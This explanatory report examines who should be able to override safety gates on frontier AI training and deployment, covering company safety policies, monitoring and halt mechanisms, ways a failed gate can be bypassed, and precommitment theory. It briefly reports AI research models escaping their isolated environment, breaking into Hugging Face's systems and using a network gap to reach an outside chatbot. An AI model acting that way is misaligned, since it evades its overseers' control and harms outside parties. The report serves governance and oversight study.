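# Who should be able to override the safety gates on AI training and deployment

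## What a deployment gate is and what it means to override one

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. A deployment gate is a required test of this kind that blocks further training, use by the company's own staff, or public release until the model passes. Developers create most gates themselves and set them out in frontier safety policies, their published rules for managing catastrophic risk from their models.

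The idea is only a few years old. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described an early form of it, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections are missing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, while the other three gave none for deployment.

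### The parts of a gate

A gate has a test, a threshold, a verdict and a consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. OpenAI runs the test, a set of automated evaluations, on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the gate blocks the model or requires safeguards, and OpenAI describes it in words. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

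Nobody can score a model directly against a sentence like that, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", levels of performance on the automated tests that suggest the model may have reached the actual threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, gives an example of a fully numerical threshold, which a model crosses when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

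The verdict is the finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the consequence is what must follow, which is rarely a flat prohibition. At OpenAI's "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. At the Critical level it needs them during development too, and the 2025 text required a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified those safeguards. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that Astra had become OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company therefore needed stronger safeguards. Shipping a model that has crossed a threshold is an override only if somebody decides to ship it without the required safeguards.

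### Where gates sit

Developers can place gates during training, before staff use the model, and before release. METR's template puts light, mostly automated checks at each doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods). It adds more of these checks before new teams get access, the model receives new tools, or the model runs significant internal operations. It reserves the full assessment for just before release.

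OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the whole sequence of stages in a model's life, from research to internal deployment to external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

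The review has to establish different things at each stage because the protections change. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the policy from 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave as intended, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Training runs have no live internet connection, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it acts. External deployment comes after further safety tests, a second look at the alerts that monitors raised during staff use and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

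The middle gate covers internal deployment, where a model with access to the company's own code and infrastructure can do damage before it reaches any customer. This gate is easy to overlook because "deployment" suggests public release. Anthropic has a check at the same point, and its *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to the review process.

The gate during training is the least settled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that such arguments could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation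 or nuclear power.

### What machines decide and what people decide

Software already does part of the work. It runs the evaluations, compares the scores with preset levels and, in some cases, acts without waiting for anyone. If an OpenAI research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the job automatically. The output of these models also stops if the system for halting them becomes unavailable, EconoTimes reported. Engineers call such a design fail-closed: if the check breaks or gets no answer, the activity stops. (Some proposals would extend this to alerts that nobody picks up.)

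Automatic pauses are attractive because people can be slow to respond. On September 20, 2026, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for another two and a half hours.

Most release gates today end in a human decision. At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing by experts. The group reaches its finding through what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet newer legal requirements in California and the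 EU, keeps the same approach. An older OpenAI rule, quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's survey, was more mechanical and allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks.

There are good reasons to leave room for judgment. A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold merely because it could not rule that out, a caution no fixed score would have produced. But when people decide the verdict, a company can get past its own gate by reaching a lenient one instead of issuing an override, and the two can look much the same from outside.

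### Going ahead and stopping

A release override is a decision to release a model after the gate has blocked it. A stop power is the authority to halt a model that the gate has cleared. People often call both "the override", which hides how different they are.

Anthropic's leadership used something like a stop power in November 2026, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). That reason applies to the company's work as a whole, whether or not any one model fails a test. By contrast, OpenAI used a gate in the ordinary way when it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards.

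The power to stop a model and the power to release one that failed a gate need not belong to the same person, mainly because a mistaken release can cause irreversible harm, while a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a model, including a junior engineer who notices something odd at night, and to let few people, or none, release one that failed. An executive who answers for a launch date also has an incentive to dismiss a failed test, and so is badly placed to judge whether it matters.

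Stopping work also has drawbacks, however. OpenAI halted a good deal of its research computing in August 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* described how work resumed. The company assessed workloads one by one before letting them restart, and a significant number stayed paused. It gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to secured environments, so the halt had presumably interrupted some of that work too. The episode also suggests that restarting should be a separate decision, because if everyone who can stop a job can also restart it, anyone in that group who disagrees with a stop can undo it.

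### What can be undone

An override matters more when it can't be reversed. A developer can pause a training run and later continue from a saved copy. It can also switch off hosted access, where users send requests to a model on the company's servers. But withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack that a customer has already carried out with it, and pausing a run does not undo harm the model has already done outside its environment. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, was harm of the second kind.

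A developer can withdraw a hosted model if overriding the gate was a mistake, but it cannot recall published weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. OpenAI therefore counts the release of weights as a new deployment that may need its own assessment, even if the model is already in public use. Its evaluators should then test what the model can do after an attacker trains it further.

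### Four ways past a failed gate

Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 hacking tasks. Its rule is not to release a model that solves 20 or more until a system for detecting misuse is running. A new model solves 23, the launch is in two weeks, and the detection system is two months from ready. The developer still has four ways to release the model on time.

It can **waive** the requirement, which means giving recorded, one-time permission to proceed without meeting it. The score stays at 23% and the threshold at 20%, but a named person signs a statement that this model may be released anyway, perhaps only to vetted customers and for sixty days. This is the simplest kind of release override, and its great advantage is that everyone can later see who made the decision and why.

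It can **retest**. Sometimes it should, for instance if a software fault spoiled the first run. But a model that failed will often pass a retest by chance alone. If its true success rate is 23% and each retest draws 100 fresh tasks of the same difficulty, it will score below 20%, and so pass, about one time in five. Given three retests, it has a roughly even chance of passing at least once. A developer can guard against this by pooling the results. Scores of 23 and 19, for example, make 42 out of 200, or 21%, which is still a fail. Retesting can also make a verdict stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, in August 2026, the company had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Two weeks and several evaluations later, it concluded that the model was.

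It can **reinterpret** the result. Reviewers decide that in five of the 23 solved tasks, the model found the answer in a file the testers had left behind. That leaves 18, so the model passes. The reviewers may well be right, and OpenAI's framework calls for its committee to consider how sound the testing was. But the review is unfair if they examine only the successes, because the model may have nearly finished some of the 77 failed tasks before running out of time.

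Or it can **amend** the rule itself, say by raising the threshold from 20% to 25%. An amendment reaches further than a waiver, because every later model that scores 24% also passes, without anyone having to sign off. Amendments are also routine, and many have nothing to do with a pending launch. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its policy that took effect between late April and early July of this year. Under OpenAI's procedure, material changes to its governance framework go to a board committee for oversight. The company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so in principle a model could clear an amended gate before the public knew about the change.

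A rule that forbids executives from waiving a gate achieves little if they still control the retests, the interpretation and the amendments. Any proposal about who should hold the override therefore has to cover all four powers.

### Who might hold the override

One option is to let nobody override a gate, so that a company commits to its rules before it is under pressure to launch. Another is to let executives override it and give the board power to reverse them, which is closest to what the large developers do now. The power could also go to the engineers and safety staff who know the tests best, to an outside regulator, or to several people who must all agree before a blocked model can proceed.

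The choice between them depends largely on three disputed questions. The first is what happened, in other industries and in AI so far, when people overrode safeguards and when they could not. If overrides caused most of the damage, that favors a gate nobody can override, but someone needs that power if much of the damage came from safeguards that failed when no one could step in. The second is how accurate the gates are and how often people override them. A gate that regularly blocks harmless models needs some way around it, while one that people bypass every month provides little protection. The third is whether competition makes a gate ineffective no matter who controls it. If a rival's launch would pressure any executive, engineer or committee into approving an override, then changing who in the company holds that power makes little difference, and the debate shifts to rules that also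 bind rivals.

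## The case for gates that nobody can override

A developer usually writes the rules for a gate long before it has a model to test. By the time anyone considers overriding the gate, the company has spent the training money, promised customers a release date and perhaps heard that a rival is about to launch. People who want a gate with no override expect the earlier decision to be better, even if the same executives make both. Removing the override is a form of what economists and philosophers call precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices in advance to guard against temptation.

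### Why a free hand can do worse

The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begged to be released. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), used the story as a model of how a rational person deals with a weakness he foresees. An executive who expects to judge less well during launch week has the same reason to give up the power to approve a blocked model.

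Giving up options can also change what other people do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who visibly cannot make a concession often gets better terms than one who can. If a product team knows that nobody at the company can waive a missing safeguard, it gains nothing by lobbying for a waiver and has more reason to help build the safeguard.

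A third version of the argument assumes no weakness of will. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a planner who knows how the economy works and wants only what society wants. They showed that this planner can still do worse by choosing the best action at every moment than by following a rule. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize, partly for this work, called this the time consistency problem.

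Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Once houses exist, though, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed the government would refuse to do this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that a government free to decide later will protect them, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. Society ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each decision was reasonable at the time.

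People make a first decision, x₁, and a policy, π₂, follows it. A planner who chooses π₂ after x₁ has happened treats x₁ as fixed, even though x₁ depended on what people expected π₂ to be. The planner therefore leaves out the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the effect of x₁ on social welfare. Deciding late gives the best result only if one of those two effects is zero. Nothing makes tomorrow's planner care about the expectations people hold today, and Kydland and Prescott stressed that this problem arises even for a planner who weighs the entire future.

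Teams at an AI company sign customers and set launch dates before the safeguards are finished, because they expect leadership to decide that release is the best choice once so much has been spent. Leadership may even be right by then. A gate that nobody can override removes that expectation, much as a law against building on a flood plain stops people from building houses there and counting on the government to protect them later. The gate's main benefit comes months before any test, when managers decide how many engineers to put on safeguards.

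This argument supports rules, but they don't have to be simple. They can contain exceptions, as long as somebody writes them down beforehand. For example, a gate might allow a model's release to a hundred vetted hospitals under set conditions, and using that exception wouldn't be an override. The difficulty is with situations that nobody thought to list.

### How much flexibility to keep

Economists who accepted the case for commitment soon asked how much commitment was wise. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that a central bank with a two percent inflation target should depart from it in a bank run or a war, and that a government can't list every such event in advance. But if the government tells the bank to use its judgment, an upcoming election may also come to count as a good reason to depart from the target.

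Her answer, first published as a formal model in 1992, is an override that does political harm to the government that uses it. The government appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is, and keeps the power to dismiss or overrule that person. In ordinary times, the harm would outweigh anything the government would gain. In an extreme crisis the gain would be larger, so the banker, who can see this, gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. The government gets flexibility when it most needs it, without ever using the override.

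For a safety gate, this would mean that an executive could release a blocked model only by accepting a real penalty, such as having to sign a public statement that the model had failed. However, safety reviewers who expect an executive to overrule them may give way, as the central banker does, and find that the model passed after all. That kind of accommodation is useful in monetary policy, but in a safety review it hides the override.

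Something also has to make a commitment hard to break. A general who destroys the bridge behind his army creates a physical barrier to retreat, but most institutions rely on what Lohmann calls audience costs, the punishment that observers will inflict on whoever breaks a commitment. Voters can remove a government but can't easily tell a justified exception from a betrayal, while specialists can tell the difference but have less power to punish. The German central bank regularly missed its monetary targets, explained why to an expert audience, and kept its reputation. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) adds that breaking a stronger commitment carries a heavier penalty, which is a key reason why policymakers avoid making strong ones.

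In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a person who will later learn something useful about his own needs but will also be tempted to overspend. The best restriction he can place on himself always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions he needs no other restriction. A developer could copy the idea by letting executives waive lesser requirements but letting nobody waive the few that guard against mass casualties.

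### A model with one override holder

A calculation shows when it is worth letting one person override a gate. Suppose a gate has just blocked a model, and the model is dangerous with probability p. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of D, and blocking a safe one causes a loss of B. The person with the override releases a dangerous model with probability a and a safe one with probability b.

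The override does good when it frees a safe model, which saves (1−p)bB on average. It does harm when it frees a dangerous one, which costs paD on average. Allowing overrides therefore pays only if

(1−p)bB > paD.

Suppose p = 0.3, D = 100, B = 5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which are illustrative numbers and don't come from a real gate. The left side is 0.7 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.8 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, so the override should not exist. This is somewhat surprising, because seven in ten of the blocked models are harmless and the holder judges both kinds correctly four times out of five, but one bad release does as much harm as twenty needless blocks. If nothing else changes, the override is worthwhile only when a falls below about 0.09, meaning the holder lets through fewer than one in ten of the dangerous models.

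The answer changes with the assumptions, as these variations on the same made-up numbers show.

| Assumption changed | Average gain | Average loss | Does the override pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 6 | No |
| Only one blocked model in ten is dangerous (p = 0.1) | 3.6 | 2 | Yes |
| Blocking a safe model is four times as costly (B = 20) | 11.2 | 6 | Yes |
| Launch pressure makes the holder lenient (a = 0.5, b = 0.9) | 3.15 | 15 | No |
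| A personal price makes the holder cautious (a = 0.04, b = 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.2 | Yes |

The last row is a simplified version of Lohmann's proposal. A penalty for overriding helps if it deters the holder from releasing dangerous models much more than it deters them from releasing safe ones. That is plausible if the holder has real evidence about each model, and less plausible if the holder is mostly responding to a deadline.

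Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that p is not fixed, because teams that expect a waiver will bring less carefully prepared models to the gate. That weakens the case for an override. But B is sometimes large. If defenders need a blocked model to repair software that attackers are already exploiting, a wrong block could do nearly as much harm as a wrong release, and a gate with no exceptions would be a bad rule.

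### Anthropic's promise to pause

The calculation assumes that the threshold is sensible, and the theory assumes that the rule won't change once it is written. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tested both assumptions between September 2023 and February 2026.

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of increasing strictness. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it was developing them faster than it could meet the matching safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally.

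Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests meant to give warning slightly before the danger point. If a model set off a warning before the next level's safeguards for storing it securely were ready, the company would pause training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until those safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that point, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

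Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for the company to have a dangerous model just because other companies had them. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Executives had no general power to waive the policy's requirements, but Anthropic as a company had two ways to change them. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, it could imagine loosening the restrictions after consulting governments. The board could also amend any of the requirements at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with governance powers over the company, as long as the change was public before it took effect.

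### Thresholds set before the facts

When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy in 2023, it knew that it was guessing. The policy compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it" and left the levels above ASL-3 for later. Version 1.0 would have required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to surviving and spreading on its own. By October 2024, when version 2.0 appeared, the company had concluded that a model with those abilities would not need such strict safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If nobody had been able to change the gate, a model might have stayed blocked for a reason Anthropic no longer believed.

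The testing rules also needed revision. Version 1.0 required tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late because staff were improving the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that they would not have to rush. It had also failed to establish the promised safety margin in one area, because the company's methods could not measure it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these small lapses posed minimal risk, but they show how a precise rule can push people toward worse testing.

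But whoever can correct a mistaken rule can also loosen an inconvenient one, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy widened the emergency exception to cover a rival crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for help to state weapons programs, but dropped the promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the month in which Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It removed the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic's reasons were respectable, because the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which theft by an employee would hardly affect. But the company still narrowed the security requirements just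 as they were taking effect.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the core pledge, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

By then the company was having trouble telling whether its models had crossed the thresholds. In biology, Anthropic explained, models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that confidently ruling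 this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Two weeks later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that the new version dropped the language implying a pause. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, but moved stronger ones, including security against theft by governments, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It removed the junior-researcher threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It replaced the commitments it dropped with regular public Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding.

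Anthropic gave three reasons. The tests were ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For this last reason, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to pass, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. It also argued that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

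Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. His account of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), puts more weight on faults in the old design. He argues that a public goal motivates a company if it is ambitious but achievable, as was the ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That goal needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have met it without something like the RSP. People generally took the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to manage that short of stopping development, potentially for years. The goal produced little urgency. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive.

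Karnofsky's most important claim is that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown, which could do the company great damage. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls because of this pressure. As the leading advocate of the change, he had an interest in describing the old policy as harmful. But this is also an insider's admission that doesn't flatter the company, and it fits what happened with Opus 4.6, where the verdict rested on judgment and an unwelcome one carried a severe penalty.

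### What outsiders made of it

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly, since using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added, and they had never thought a pause likely. But they also saw a real loss, because breaking the pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits unacceptable risk and justifies release regardless would draw much less attention. The new reports also leave Anthropic largely "grading its own homework". They thought the company could have bound itself in less demanding ways, for instance by guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals.

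Other readers saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to act on it, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and that the company had benefited from their trust. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had once told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and in bold type on the second page. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were, and did not mean that they could never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted out.

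Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, though he points out that the company could always revise the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, said he had never believed in it.

The critics generally did not want Anthropic to keep its promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought dropping it was right, but insisted that the company be held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a pause that made no sense just because it had promised one.

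### Whether self-binding failed

A company can sometimes bind itself. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, although it could not prove that its model had crossed the threshold for requiring it, and put considerable effort into the safeguards. The company obeyed the gate while the burden of doing so was tolerable. Strictly speaking, nobody overrode its pledge to pause either, because the company amended the rule before any pause was required.

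It was also a weak binding by the standards of the theory. Ulysses could not untie himself because his crew held the ropes, but Anthropic's board could change the policy. The Trust had only a right to be consulted, and a change could take effect as soon as it was public. The only remaining constraint was audience costs, and the audience was a small group of specialists who mostly agreed that the new policy made more sense. They could damage Anthropic's reputation, and to some extent did, but they had little other power over the company.

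Better drafting could have fixed several of the faults. The policy could have made a narrower release the first response to a failed test and reserved a full pause for the clearest dangers, so that less depended on each uncertain result. It could also have required six months' notice before any loosening took effect, and kept models already in testing under the old rules. Either provision would have let Anthropic correct its mistakes while making it harder to loosen a limit that a particular model was about to exceed. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so a notice period need not have prevented it.

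Pressure on the people who judge the tests is harder to prevent. In the model's terms, forbidding overrides does not reduce *a* to zero, because some dangerous AI systems will still get through on a lenient reading of the tests. This is a good reason to keep the judges separate from those who gain from the launch, whatever the rule on overrides.

The pledge was a poor guide to when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic never paused under it, but paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after giving it up, when no rule required a pause. Leaders can evidently choose caution without being bound to it. But staff, customers and rivals can't plan around such a choice in advance, and Kydland and Prescott attributed most of the benefit of a rule to that planning.

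On balance, Anthropic's experience is better evidence that its commitment was badly designed than that commitments fail in general, though it is only one case. No company can fix the commitment's deepest flaw by itself, because a board that adopts a six-month notice period can also repeal it. A gate is beyond the company's reach only if someone outside has a say over amendments, through a contract, a license or a law. That outsider will sometimes be slow to correct a threshold that everyone inside knows is wrong.

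## The case for executives, with a board that can reverse them

Executives can correct a bad safety rule the same day, while an outsider with a say over the rules may be slow to do so. This is one reason the large AI developers leave the final decision on a blocked model to their own leaders. Some developers also have a board that can, on paper, reverse those leaders. It is less certain that the board can do so in practice, because most of what it knows about a model comes from the people whose decision it is reviewing.

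### What executives know and can do

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh a failed test against how well the safeguards work, how secure the weights are, which customers would get the model first and how long a repair would take. The testers know some of this, and the security and product teams know the rest. The chief executive hears from all of them and can also change these conditions by moving staff or narrowing the launch.

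Anthropic's latest delay is a strong example of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore put off pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco described the step as a pause in general releases, but Amodei's words concern training. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

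Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team and to replace outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

A board could have ordered a delay, but it would have struggled to choose the engineers or to judge how much security work six weeks would allow. Amodei also did not need a failed test to act, because Anthropic had clarified in its policy in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

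Executives can also act quickly. When an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot in September, the job ended two and a half hours after human review began, and having to assemble a quorum of directors probably wouldn't have made that any faster. But speed is a much better argument for letting executives stop a model than for letting them override a gate to release one. Directors can meet by video within a day or two, and delaying a finished model that long does little harm unless defenders need it at once.

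Giving the decision to an executive also makes responsibility clearer. If one named person approves a release, employees, customers and courts know whom to hold to account, whereas a committee spreads the blame so widely that its members feel little of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is a chief executive judging his own record. The November delay supports his claim, but in that case he stopped work that no gate had blocked. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards is more relevant, because its executives waited when a gate blocked a launch.

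### Why they should not have the last word

Investors judge the same executives on revenue, growth and whether the next model arrives before a rival's. Many of these executives hold a good deal of stock, so a late launch costs them money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) conceded that companies competing for money can drag down each other's standards and so make AI more dangerous. Even at Anthropic, which its founders set up with safety in mind, Karnofsky described pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

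Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to distort a decision. Take the made-up numbers from the earlier calculation, in which releasing a dangerous model costs society 100 and blocking a safe one costs 5. If a blocked model is dangerous with probability p, society should want it released only when

100p < 5(1−p),

which means when p is below about 4.8%. Now suppose that needless delay costs the executive 5 as well, but that a disaster can cost the executive at most 20, in the form of a lost job, worthless shares and a ruined name. Strangers bear the rest. For the executive, the release is worthwhile when

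20p < 5(1−p),

or when p is below 20%. An honest executive who follows these personal stakes will therefore release every model whose chance of being dangerous lies between 4.8% and 20%, and society would want all of those blocked. Heavier penalties narrow the gap, but no penalty on one person can match the harm of a catastrophe.

The case for a board check is that a director who isn't responsible for a launch has less to lose from delaying it. That case is weaker the less independent the director is. Someone who sits on the board because of a large investment in the company stands to lose from a delay much as the executive does.

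### Who decides under the published rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but version 3.4 is still the newest one listed there, so the policy's decision rights have not changed since July.

Under that version, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other staff look for gaps in it. The draft and the staff comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only afterwards.

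Anthropic makes one exception, for marginal-risk arguments, in which a company claims that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose it. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This puts the strongest check on the easiest excuse to find, since a company can nearly always point to a rival. But whether the argument played a major role is a judgment call, and the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the RSO. Executives who want to avoid the two votes have a reason to mention rivals only in passing in the report.

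The timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports weakens the check further. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and it briefs the Trust regularly. Still, customers may have been using a model for weeks before the directors receive the full report that covers it.

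OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was still in force this September, when the company rated Astra as Critical under it. The newer Frontier Governance Framework and the November policy on managing frontier risk apply alongside it. In late September, OpenAI was also working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can recommend a release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership, in practice the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject these recommendations, or decide without waiting for them. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse one or order a different course.

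OpenAI also has a rule for marginal risk. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require a board vote.

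Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework all leave the decision to management too. The table is based on their 2025 texts.

| Company | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who can amend the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | The same experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The board, through its general powers; the policy has no reversal procedure | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO, after consulting the LTBT |
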